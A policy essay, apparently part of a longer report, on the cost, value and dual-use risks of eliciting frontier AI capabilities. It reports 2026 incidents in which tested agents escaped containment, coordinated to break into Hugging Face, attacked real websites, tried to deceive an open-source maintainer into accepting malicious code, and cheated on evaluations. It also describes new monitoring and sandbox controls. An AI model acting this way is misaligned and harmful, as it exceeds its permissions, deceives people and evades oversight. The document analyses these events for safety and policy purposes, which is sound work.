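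Human trials are the slowest part of elicitation. The 2025 laboratory trial of 153 novices was too small to rule out a moderate benefit from AI. If 5% of people would finish without a model and 10% with one, researchers would need about 430 people in each group, more than five times as many as took part, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance. They would have to pay for laboratory space and supervision for everyone, and newer models would appear before they published. Such trials are worth their price mainly where nothing cheaper measures the danger, as in biology.

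Secure infrastructure has no public price either. Testers have to protect the model's weights from theft and keep capable agents away from real targets. OpenAI failed to contain its agents during an evaluation, and they broke into Hugging Face. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess the most capable models. It calls the extra cost manageable because these centres already have secure facilities and technical staff. That is plausible, but the paper gives no figure, and facilities built for other defence work may need changes.

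### Tests that outlast the release schedule

Even a well-funded tester can run out of time. Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, warned in June 2026 that a full test may take longer than the release schedule allows.

Arithmetic supports him. Suppose an agent processes 1,000 tokens a second, including text it rereads. An attempt with 50 million tokens takes 14 hours, and one with 5 billion takes 58 days. The tester can run all 1,000 attempts at once, but can't divide a single long attempt among many machines, because each step depends on the last. Several short attempts can replace a long one fairly well on some tasks but poorly on others, as the results on FrontierMath suggested.

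The American government's timetable is shorter. Under Executive Order 14409, it can ask participating developers to hand over models with advanced cyber capabilities up to 30 days before their first release to trusted partners. An agent working at 1,000 tokens a second would get through only about 2.6 billion tokens in 30 days. Time pressure also affects the people who read the results. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) argue that release decisions are increasingly rushed, and that a safety report may no longer show that anyone has understood the risks. They draw on other people's work and their own analysis, but don't measure how rushed any developer was.

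In *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, a talk at the ICML machine-learning conference, Brown proposed judging models by curves of performance against compute. He also wanted developers to update their preparedness frameworks to account for realistic use of large amounts of compute. A curve saves testing time only if testers can extrapolate it reliably beyond the budgets they had time to try, and UK AISI is still working on how to do that. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) reported the institute's warning that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive".

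Developers have two other ways to avoid the problem. They can start long tests on an unfinished version of the model, then check whether the final version differs in ways that matter. Or they can release the model with restrictions, continue testing, and lift the restrictions if the results are good. The second option replaces a delay with a few months of restrictions, which may be much less of a burden, but it isn't available to a developer that publishes the model's weights.

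### What funders spend now

The published budgets are for whole organisations. DSIT (2025), the British department responsible for UK AISI, has set out the institute's funding to 2030. The American centre's figures come from Gates and Szakal's *NIST Budget Update* (2026), a presentation by officials of the standards agency that houses it, and Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). METR announced its largest known award in *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024), and *Model Evaluation and Threat Research Inc*, a profile by an outside company, Impala, lists METR's spending. The last row, from Tom's Hardware (2026), is for scale.

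| Who | Amount | Period | What it covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | £66 million, then £60 million a year | 2025/26, then planned to 2029/30 | Whole institute | DSIT, October 2025 |
| American centre | Up to $10 million | Fiscal 2026 | Whole centre | Roll Call, June 2026 |
| American centre, budget request | $28 million | Fiscal 2027 | Whole centre | Gates and Szakal, June 2026 |
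| American centre, House bill | $20 million a year | Fiscal 2027 to 2032 | Whole centre | Roll Call, June 2026 |
| METR | $8.2 million | 2025 | Whole organisation | Impala, 2025 figures |
| METR's share of a $38 million award | About $17 million | Announced October 2024 | Evaluations for dangerous capabilities | METR, October 2024 |
| Open Philanthropy | $0.2 million to $5 million per grant | 6 months to 2 years | Benchmarks, science of evaluation or access for evaluators | Open Philanthropy, 2025 |
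| Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta | About $725 billion | Planned for 2026 | All capital spending | Tom's Hardware, 2026 |

None of these figures is for elicitation methodology alone. The closest are from Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, whose call included research on elicitation methods, but they are typical sizes for single grants, not its total spending. So nobody outside these organisations can say how much the world spends on elicitation research, or how much a "large" programme would add. An £8 million group would cost 13% of UK AISI's planned annual budget, and about as much as METR's whole operation, or more.

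British funding is due to fall slightly and then stay flat until 2030, while the number of tokens needed to test the best hacking models may grow severalfold each year. The institute has priority access to government computing facilities worth over £1.5 billion, so it can use more computing than its budget alone would buy, but it will probably still have to choose more carefully what to test.

Jay Obernolte, the Republican who sponsored the US House bill, called its $20 million a year "insufficient". He offered an amendment for $100 million but withdrew it, admitting that nobody yet knew how much the centre needed. He also offered and withdrew an amendment to lift the bill's cap on how many technical experts the centre could hire.

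More money wouldn't solve the centre's other problems. AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (November 2026) found that the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, and that officials had asked its staff to report informally to the White House. If the centre keeps its results private, outsiders can't check its elicitation, and other testers can't learn from it.

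The capital spending of four large companies shows that the AI industry could afford far more testing. Whether more testing would be worth the price depends on what else the money could buy.

### Assuming that the model is dangerous

A developer that can't rule out a dangerous ability could apply safeguards without settling the argument about elicitation. Anthropic did this in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under stronger protections. It had not established that the model crossed the threshold for helping people with basic technical training make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, but it could no longer clearly rule this out. In July 2025 OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and carry out tasks, as High capability in biology without definitive evidence that it was. The company did the same for cybersecurity in February 2026 with its programming model GPT-5.3-Codex.

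A variation on the earlier decision example shows when this is the better choice. A dangerous release still costs 100 and a restriction costs 10, but the developer now thinks there is a 90% chance that the model is dangerous. After a clean result from a test that detects 90% of dangerous models, the chance is still 47%, and release makes sense only below 10%. A clean result changes the decision only if the detection rate is above 98.8%. Even a perfect test would be worth only 1, because there is a 10% chance that the model is harmless and the test avoids a restriction that costs 10.

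In general, when a developer would otherwise restrict the model, a perfect test is worth

(1 − p)C

where p is the chance that the model is dangerous and C is the cost of the restriction. If the test costs more than that in money and delay, the developer should apply the safeguards and skip it. The calculation depends on C as much as on p:

| Chance that the model is dangerous | Cost of restriction | Detection rate needed | Value of a perfect test |
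|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10 | 56% | 8 |
| 90% | 10 | 98.8% | 1 |
| 20% | 1 | 96% | 0.8 |
| 90% | 60 | 83% | 6 |

The third row is the most awkward for supporters of elicitation research. If developers can make safeguards narrow enough to bother almost no one, testing loses most of its value, even for a model that is probably harmless. Anthropic designed its May 2025 usage restrictions to affect only a narrow set of topics related to such weapons. Spending on cheaper, more precise safeguards could therefore compete directly with spending on elicitation.

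The last row favours testing. Precaution is practical when it means adding a filter for questions about pathogens, but at OpenAI's Critical level it could mean halting development. Few companies would do that on suspicion alone, and a company that did would have a strong reason to pay for a better test.

Precaution also causes losses when the assumption is wrong. Suppose the developer believes that 90% of such models are dangerous when the true figure is 20%. Out of every 100 models, it restricts 80 harmless ones, and it gives up the average saving of 6.2 per model that the 90% test would have brought. Much of that loss falls on biologists and security researchers with legitimate questions. The example also assumes that restrictions prevent all the harm. If they prevent only 80% of it, a dangerous model still does 20 units of harm, and at the developer's 90% estimate the expected loss from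 releasing a model with restrictions rises from 10 to 28. A developer that has classified its model as dangerous may then wrongly believe that the restrictions have removed the danger.

Someone also has to produce the 90% figure. Anthropic became less confident about Claude Opus 4 because its tests showed growing knowledge of dangerous subjects. It still relied on evaluations to conclude that Opus 4 didn't need the next level of protection, and that the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 didn't need the protections it had given Opus. So precaution removes the need for a precise measurement near one threshold, but the developer faces the same problem at the next one.

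### Security, safeguards, alignment and regulation

Protecting a model's weights is worthwhile under a wide range of estimates of its abilities, since a thief could remove the safeguards and keep finding better ways to elicit its capabilities for years. Elicitation research can't prevent that. Secure access for outside evaluators would help with both security and elicitation, since tighter security otherwise makes their testing harder.

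Some safeguards barely depend on how a model scores on capability tests. A developer can isolate its agents from the internet, log what they do and require a person to approve risky actions. These measures can limit the damage from abilities that nobody thought to test, which is a major advantage over elicitation. But the developer still has to test them against capable attackers and models that try to get around them. That testing takes many of the same skills as elicitation, so cutting elicitation research to pay for safeguards could leave the safeguards poorly tested.

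Alignment research aims to make models less inclined to cause harm, addressing failures like that of GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI shelved because of how it behaved. The UK government has funded a £5 million AI security research programme, run by UK AISI, with grants of up to £200,000 for work such as preventing misuse and protecting critical systems. An elicitation group at £8 million a year would cost as much as 40 of the largest grants, and a small grant loses less money if it fails. Nobody has measured which would reduce risk more, and the grants cover varied work whose results are hard to compare with a detection rate.

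Work for regulation changes the probability that a developer acts on a test result. In the decision example, if that probability is only 10%, making the 90% test perfect adds 0.18 to the test's value, while raising the probability to 20% adds 0.62. If the probability is already 90%, making the test perfect adds 1.62, while raising the probability another ten percentage points still adds only 0.62. Better tests and stronger rules therefore make each other more valuable, and a funder should work on whichever is weaker.

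For developers that have made no firm commitments, the weak point is probably the rules. AP reported that Donald Trump had asked leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary pact, and that his administration had not said how it would monitor them. A funder who thinks a campaign could change this has good reason to fund it before a large methods programme. But nobody knows how much it would cost to raise the chance from 10% to 20%, and some campaigns achieve nothing.

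### Who should pay

Developers are the obvious candidates to pay for elicitation. They create the risk, profit from the models, and can run them at cost. A $1 million test is a trivial expense for a company spending billions on data centres. If developers pay, testing becomes part of the product's price, as it does for drugs and aircraft, and charities can spend their money on something else.

Evaluators may go easy on whoever pays them. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* draws this lesson from the collapse of Enron, the American energy company. It also argues that philanthropy is too unpredictable and too small to fund independent assessment at the scale required. It proposes that developers pay into a common fund for assessments, so that no evaluator depends on the company whose model it tests.

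A common fund would make each evaluator less dependent on a single developer. It would do less to reduce evaluators' dependence on the industry as a whole, because companies that contribute voluntarily can also stop together. The least careful developer also has the most reason not to contribute. A compulsory levy would avoid both problems if a public body set the amount and chose the evaluators, but it would need a law, and Congress has struggled to settle even the budget of one small centre. Government funding is the other way to keep evaluators independent, but AP's report on the American centre suggests that it can bring political pressure.

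METR shows how hard it is for an evaluator to be fully independent of developers. METR says it is funded by donations, but developers have given it free tokens and access to their models. This help mattered less when a run cost $10. At $1 million per test, eight tests would cost nearly as much as METR spent in all of 2025, so an evaluator of its size could use the largest budgets only with the developers' help. AP noted that the companies can also choose not to use outside evaluators at all.

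Regulators also depend on AI companies for expertise. Tech Policy Press' *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* argues that real enforcement is impossible if the only people able to audit AI systems work for the companies being regulated. A levy could pay for auditors, but training enough of them would take years.

It seems reasonable for developers and public or charitable funders to share the cost. Running tests on a particular model is an ordinary cost of selling it, so the developer should pay, preferably through a fund it doesn't control. No single company has much reason to pay for all the research into shared methods, because competitors can use the results for free. Checks on the quality of a developer's own elicitation are the clearest case for public or charitable money, since a company has little to gain from paying someone to show that its reassuring results are wrong.

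## The objection that the research is dual-use

Better elicitation techniques could help developers build more capable products sooner, and help attackers do more harm with a model they already have. The tests themselves can also cause damage, because testers give a capable model tools, remove its safeguards and ask it to attempt something dangerous.

### Christiano's argument

The best-known reply to the worry about speeding up AI is *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (2023), by the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano. He wrote it at the request of ARC Evals, the team that later became METR, to address how much the team should publish about the AI agents it tested. Christiano favoured publishing tasks, results and discussion of the agents' strengths and weaknesses. He would even publish details of agent design that slightly improved on the state of the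 art, if they were hard to separate from the results.

Christiano accepted that improving AI agents would attract investment and speed up progress, but he thought slower progress later would partly offset this. In 2023 companies were spending billions on larger models. If they spent only millions on agents, easy improvements to agents would accumulate, and developers would make them all quickly once investment increased. Making some of them early would leave fewer for later. Christiano guessed that speeding up AI by one day through better agents would slow it by about half a day later, and he was sympathetic to estimates from 0 to 0.9 days.

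He also thought an extra day would be worth more later, once AI systems are very powerful, because researchers could then study the dangerous behaviour directly and governments would pay more attention. He guessed that an extra day at that stage would be about twice as useful for technical safety work as a day in 2023, and more useful still for policy.

If g is the number of days given back and v is the value of a later day compared with a day now, the net loss from one day of acceleration is

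1 − gv

| Days given back (g) | Value of a later day (v) | Net effect of one day's acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 day lost |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 days lost |
| 0.5 | 2 | No loss |
| 0.9 | 2 | 0.8 days gained |

On Christiano's central guesses, the acceleration does no net harm. Small changes to either guess can make it substantially harmful or beneficial, which is presumably why he called himself ambivalent about speeding up agents.

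Christiano was much more confident about the benefits of understanding. Developers who underestimate their models invest too little in security and other precautions, and governments react mainly to evidence of dangerous abilities. He thought realistic improvements in understanding could cut the risk by tens of percent. His "wild guess" was that the benefits of sharing information about capabilities were 5 to 10 times the costs of acceleration. Even if he overstated that ratio fourfold, the benefits would still exceed the costs. But he had measured neither the benefits nor the costs, and he warned that the post wasn't a complete or convincing argument.

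His argument also does not clearly support all elicitation research. Christiano defended publishing information about what existing agents can do, but he strongly discouraged people from improving agents as a way to make AI safer, partly because capabilities researchers would make the same improvements anyway. Measuring how often a test detects a hidden ability fits his argument well, but paying a team to invent a scaffold better than anything on the market is much closer to what he advised against.

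### The critics' two objections

Christiano argued in part that agents were an unusually safe route to powerful AI. In the agents of 2023, a language model worked through steps that a person could read and judge. If scaffolding made agents better, developers could also reach a given level of ability with a weaker, less worrying model.

One critic doubted in the comments that developers would keep building agents this way. He expected them to train agents end to end, using reinforcement learning on long tasks in complicated environments and rewarding only the outcome. The planning would then happen inside the model, where nobody could easily inspect it. Christiano replied that end-to-end training would probably make only a marginal difference to performance, and he edited the post to clarify that he meant understanding scaffolding. The critic still thought that sharing information about capabilities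 was good on balance, so they disagreed only about whether better agents were themselves good for safety.

Another commenter thought the main question was whether somebody else would have tried the technique anyway. If the public is about to connect a new model to a crude agent program, it is clearly better for evaluators to try this first in a controlled setting. But if nobody else would have built the agent, or not until much later, the evaluators have created the danger they were looking for. They usually can't know in advance which is the case. Competing companies can also abuse this reasoning, since each can justify a dangerous step by saying its rivals will take it.

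Christiano had some evidence that others usually find elicitation techniques on their own. Within two months of GPT-3's release, people had independently discovered several times that it did better when it reasoned step by step.

### How the premises have held up

The critic was largely right about how developers would build agents. Reinforcement learning is now a major part of the work at OpenAI and Anthropic, as their safety pauses in 2026 showed. OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it meant to deploy, and Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reported that its largest planned run was still on hold. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that Anthropic paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. METR also found that the companies'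 own agent programs had no clear advantage over its simpler scaffolds, which suggests that much of the skill is now in the trained model.

Christiano now seems to have been too optimistic in thinking that agents might reach human-level usefulness before they seriously exploited flaws in how people score them. METR could not get a robust estimate of GPT-5.6 Sol's ability because the model cheated so often, and in July 2026 AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Models still write out much of their reasoning, and evaluators learn a lot from it. But funders can no longer assume that making agents better is in itself good for safety.

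The half-day given back has probably shrunk too. Christiano explained in a footnote that the figure must average zero across all forms of progress, and that it tends to be positive where investment is low and negative where it is high. He thought it was still positive for all kinds of software. But agents were a neglected product in 2023 and are now among the industry's main ones. If a day of acceleration now gives back only 0.1 days, and that time is worth double, the net loss is 0.8 days instead of zero.

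Developers' own investment in agent training and scaffolding also makes it less likely that outside researchers will accelerate capabilities. Developers don't seem to publish what they spend on this work, so its scale can only be compared indirectly. CNA's *Anthropic resumes AI cyber evaluations after Claude hacking incidents* reported that Anthropic had moved about 150 product engineers to security work. That is more than twelve times the size of a standing group of a dozen elicitation researchers, and it includes only the engineers one company could spare from its products.

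Suppose a new technique would speed up AI by ten days if no developer had it, and there is a 90% chance that developers already have it or are about to find it. The expected acceleration is then one day. Subtracting the lower figure of 0.1 days given back leaves an expected loss of 0.9 days, spread over a whole research programme. This loss is real but small, and an accurate warning about a single dangerous model could easily outweigh it.

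Testing could speed up development more than this by giving developers a target for training. Developers improve what they can measure, and a good test lets them measure long, difficult work. Christiano acknowledged that better evaluations could inspire more effective research. This risk applies more to new test sets than to methods for checking how well a tester has elicited an ability.

### Results and methods

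Attackers can learn more from a published method than from a published result. If an evaluator reports that a model solved 30% of a set of hacking puzzles, an attacker learns that the model may be worth using. If the evaluator also releases the scaffold, the prompts and the training data, the attacker can use the model as well as the evaluator did.

Much of elicitation methodology is useless to attackers. An attacker needs the model to succeed only once, and has no use for a test's detection rate, the upper bound of a model's capabilities, pre-registered protocols or statistical methods. The dangerous parts are new scaffolds, specialist training data and ways to remove refusals. An attacker can use all of these on a model with public weights, but is mostly limited to prompts and scaffolding if the developer keeps the model on its own servers.

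Withholding a method also has drawbacks. Other testers can't reproduce the results to check them, and the developers who are worst at testing can't copy better methods.

A common compromise is to publish most material and share the rest privately. *Model evals for dangerous capabilities*, a 2024 list of best practices for AI companies, recommends publishing all results, and also the tasks and methods unless they are dangerous, as with tests about weapons. In those cases, it recommends publishing a small sample and offering more to other developers, governments and auditors.

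Private sharing works only while everyone involved keeps the secret. The OECD's *Unauthorized Access and Security Concerns Over Anthropic's Mythos AI Model* (2026), an AI-generated entry in its incident monitor, records that unauthorised users gained access to the restricted Mythos model through a contractor. A method may be even harder to contain than access to a model, because someone can email it.

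A summary of a method may also reveal more than it used to. In October 2026 AISI published a study of whether coding agents can rebuild biological AI tools from limited information about them, and what this means for controlling access to the tools. If agents can do this reliably, withholding the code when publishing a paper will give little protection.

### Coordinated disclosure

*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee and colleagues, 2024) proposed a more formal system, based loosely on how security researchers report software flaws. Anyone who finds a dangerous capability would report it to a coordinator in the American government. The coordinator would pass the serious reports to "defenders", such as government agencies and AI companies, to give them as much time as possible to respond before the public found out.

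They give two scenarios. In one, testers find before a model's release that it is good at hacking, and the government and developers use that ability to protect critical infrastructure. In the other, someone improves a freely available biological design tool so that it gives meaningful help with designing pathogens. The government can't withdraw the tool, but it can follow progress in the field and gradually develop countermeasures.

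The proposal suits elicitation research because many of the field's discoveries are of this second kind, in which a known model turns out to be more dangerous than anyone had thought. Defenders may have only a few months to respond. AISI found in 2026 that leading open-weight models performed about as well on hacking tests as closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. By next year, a technique that makes today's best closed model dangerous might therefore work on a model that anyone can download. Delaying publication would help only if defenders used the time to prepare.

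O'Brien and colleagues assume that good evaluations exist, which is in dispute here. Many of the experts they interviewed also thought that definitions of dangerous capabilities were too vague. Companies unsure what they had to report might flood the coordinator with trivial findings or stay silent for fear that a report would fall outside any legal protection.

In 2026 governments put only parts of such a system in place. The Business Times' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models* reported that a new American task force had said developers must report security incidents involving their models. If an elicitation team discovers that a model is more capable than people thought, that isn't a security incident, so the rule may not cover it. AP reported that the American centre that could coordinate had no permanent leader.

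### What evaluators withhold in practice

Evaluators have often published the method and withheld the name of the model. In July 2025, Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office described their joint tests of hacking ability. Britain's AISI named the benchmarks and gave technical settings but called the two open models "Model E" and "Model F". Raconteur, a business magazine, counted 22 anonymised models that AISI had evaluated but only two detailed evaluations that it had published.

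Publishing an elicitation method without naming the model tested seems to protect developers more than the public. An attacker can learn from the method without knowing which model the evaluators used, but a customer or regulator can't do much with a bad result for an unnamed model. Someone worried about attackers would do almost the reverse, naming the model and withholding the method.

The institute was more open in 2026, when it published evaluations that named the models tested: Claude Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. It also releases much of its testing software for free, including a tool that stops a test once the estimates are precise enough. In February it announced an automated technique that gets past the safeguards of the best-defended systems. Developers can use such a technique to find and fix weaknesses, but its publication shows that evaluators don't always keep attack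 methods secret.

The Standing's *White House orders federal AI-testing unit CAISI to stop publishing model evaluations* (2026) reported in June that American officials had told the centre to stop publishing assessments, after more than 40 had appeared. Companies would still submit models, but national security agencies would run the evaluations within a classified framework. This may keep some methods from attackers, but it also prevents the public from learning about dangers that concern them.

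Secrecy between governments also caused problems for evaluators. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* cited a Politico report that the White House had asked both companies to keep new models from the British institute until American authorities had tested them. The institute's director separately confirmed that no organisation outside the US had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 at its release. By 11 October, the administration had reversed its request, according to a Telegraph report cited by The Business Times. An evaluator that relies on private sharing can evidently lose access for reasons unrelated to its conduct.

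### The incidents of 2026

An earlier criticism, *Improving the safety of AI evals*, listed six risks of evaluations, including that a model might learn to deceive by practising on tests. An ordinary test doesn't change the model, so this risk arises mainly when a developer then trains the model on the results. In 2026, evaluations caused harm more directly when agents being tested acted against real people and organisations.

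In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR's investigation found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack, which seemed mainly aimed at finding out how the evaluation would score them. OpenAI had a warning beforehand, because by 4 July the agents had caused an outage in one of its internal systems. Staff opened a security incident, fixed the problems they could see and resumed the evaluations, but they had not yet understood what the agents' ability to communicate meant for containment. The attack on Hugging Face began six days later.

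On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during tests, in incidents going back to April. Anthropic later counted four incidents, all in evaluations built by the same outside partner. The partner had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but had connected it to the internet by mistake. Anthropic then searched its records for similar cases. A first scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts, and Claude reviewed them and found no other case as serious. This is somewhat reassuring, but the review relied on a model to judge the behaviour of other models, including earlier versions of itself.

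Irregular, the company that had worked with UK AISI on token budgets, made a similar mistake. According to OpenAI, one of Irregular's tests was also accidentally connected to the internet, and an OpenAI model attacked a real website that it mistook for part of the exercise. Irregular admitted in *Addressing Recent Incidents* that a supposedly fictional company name in one of its tests had matched a real web address.

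UK AISI's own incident was different because nobody had connected the agents to the internet by accident. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and to deceive the volunteer who maintained it. The volunteer refused the code. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but acknowledged that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that avoiding it had depended on human vigilance.

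Mythos 5 overstepped in 9 of its 43 runs, or 21%. This rate isn't a good estimate of how often it would do so elsewhere, because the test was unusual and the runs weren't independent. One agent left messages and accounts that later agents found and used. The institute also couldn't establish when the agents understood that their targets were real.

### Why realistic tests are dangerous

The institute gave agents internet access because human hackers have it, and because an agent that can't download the tools it needs may fail for that reason alone. It switched off the developers' safety filters because the test would otherwise have measured the filters instead of the model. It says both choices were common practice. It had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and didn't revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit*, published a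 year earlier, had warned that more capable models are harder to evaluate safely.

Other features of good elicitation probably add to the danger. Testers need very hard tasks to find a model's limits, and AISI thinks that nearly impossible tasks push models towards rule-breaking. In some of its runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to conclude that no permitted solution existed, but agents also broke rules in runs where they had everything they needed. A large token budget presumably makes rule-breaking more likely, since an agent that has run out of legitimate ideas can keep looking for illegitimate ones.

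The developers stressed that the tests were artificial. eSecurity Planet's *UK AI tests found 19 unauthorized agent actions* quotes Anthropic's statement that the conditions were "not representative of any of our production models". That is a fair point about the risk to ordinary users, but it doesn't reduce the danger of the tests, because a thorough elicitation programme would recreate those conditions many times.

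Testers can avoid some of the danger by simulating the internet as well as the target. In September AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks of this kind in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. But models may recognise a simulation, and building a convincing copy of the internet is hard.

The earlier worked example suggests how much added risk would be worth accepting. Raising a test's detection rate from 75% to 90% increased its value from 3.5 to 6.2. If the stronger elicitation could cause an accident as harmful as releasing a dangerous model, a harm of 100, it would be worth using only if it raised the chance of an accident by less than 2.7 percentage points. For an accident a tenth as harmful, the limit would be 27 points. Even within these limits, an accident could harm people who never agreed to take part in the test, such as a volunteer who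 maintains a software project.

### How the testers responded

UK AISI's security team noticed the unusual traffic on 28 July. Within about an hour, the institute had ended the runs and isolated the machines. It also stopped all related evaluations and disabled its own staff's access to the most capable models.

AISI then announced three changes. Staff must now justify internet access for each test, and the institute is building finer controls over what an agent can reach. It is introducing monitoring that can flag or block actions during a test, because its general security monitoring detected the incident only afterward. Finally, it will design evaluations on the assumption that a capable model may try to exceed its instructions, including by checking that each task has a permitted solution. The institute also said it intended to have METR review the incident independently.

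The pause didn't stop all of the institute's work for long. Its director said the institute had tested GPT-6 Astra before its public release in early September, according to ITPro. On 1 October the institute published an update on its security changes and the work that remained. Later that month, a British minister confirmed that the institute was evaluating the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*.

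Anthropic paused external cybersecurity tests of its unreleased models for several weeks and its internal tests more briefly. Before resuming the external tests on 31 August, it added a classifier that monitors for attempts to escape a test and for unexpected internet access. According to CNA, the classifier blocks the action before it happens, ends the task and alerts a person. OpenAI began to require stronger isolation for its research, which it said had caused "great cost and delays". CyberScoop reported that OpenAI also promised to look more closely at external testers' requests for internet access and at the conditions for stopping a test.

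These measures seem well matched to what went wrong, but nobody has yet shown how well they work against a model trying to get around them. The Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* warns that capabilities will outpace efforts to improve security by default.

### Which harm weighs most

The strongest dual-use argument against larger investment is that the tests themselves can cause damage. This has already happened at some of the world's best-resourced testing organisations, and more money for aggressive tests of the newest models would create more opportunities for damage. Both the danger and the need for testing grow as models become more capable.

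The dual-use objection doesn't apply equally to all elicitation research. Greenblatt and colleagues studied hidden abilities in small models that posed little danger, and Fithian improved METR's estimates without running any new tests. A funder could expand this kind of work immediately. Funding for large tests of the most capable models should depend on containment that someone outside the testing team has checked, including live monitoring and a clear rule for when to stop.

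The risk of helping attackers mainly limits what researchers should publish. They can release protocols, statistics and results while delaying or restricting new attack scaffolds and specialist training data. Speeding up AI development seems to be the smallest of the harms for research that measures abilities. But it is a good reason to refuse a grant whose main product would be a better agent, because no safeguard can stop developers from using the agent after it is published.

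A critic could reply that containment may fail however much funders spend on it, and that the most capable models would then be too dangerous to test properly. That may be true, but developers also run these models in training and in their own research, where OpenAI and Anthropic also found they had to pause work. If a company can't contain a model during a test, cancelling the test would remove only one of the model's opportunities to do harm, and the company would know less about the model it was trying to contain.
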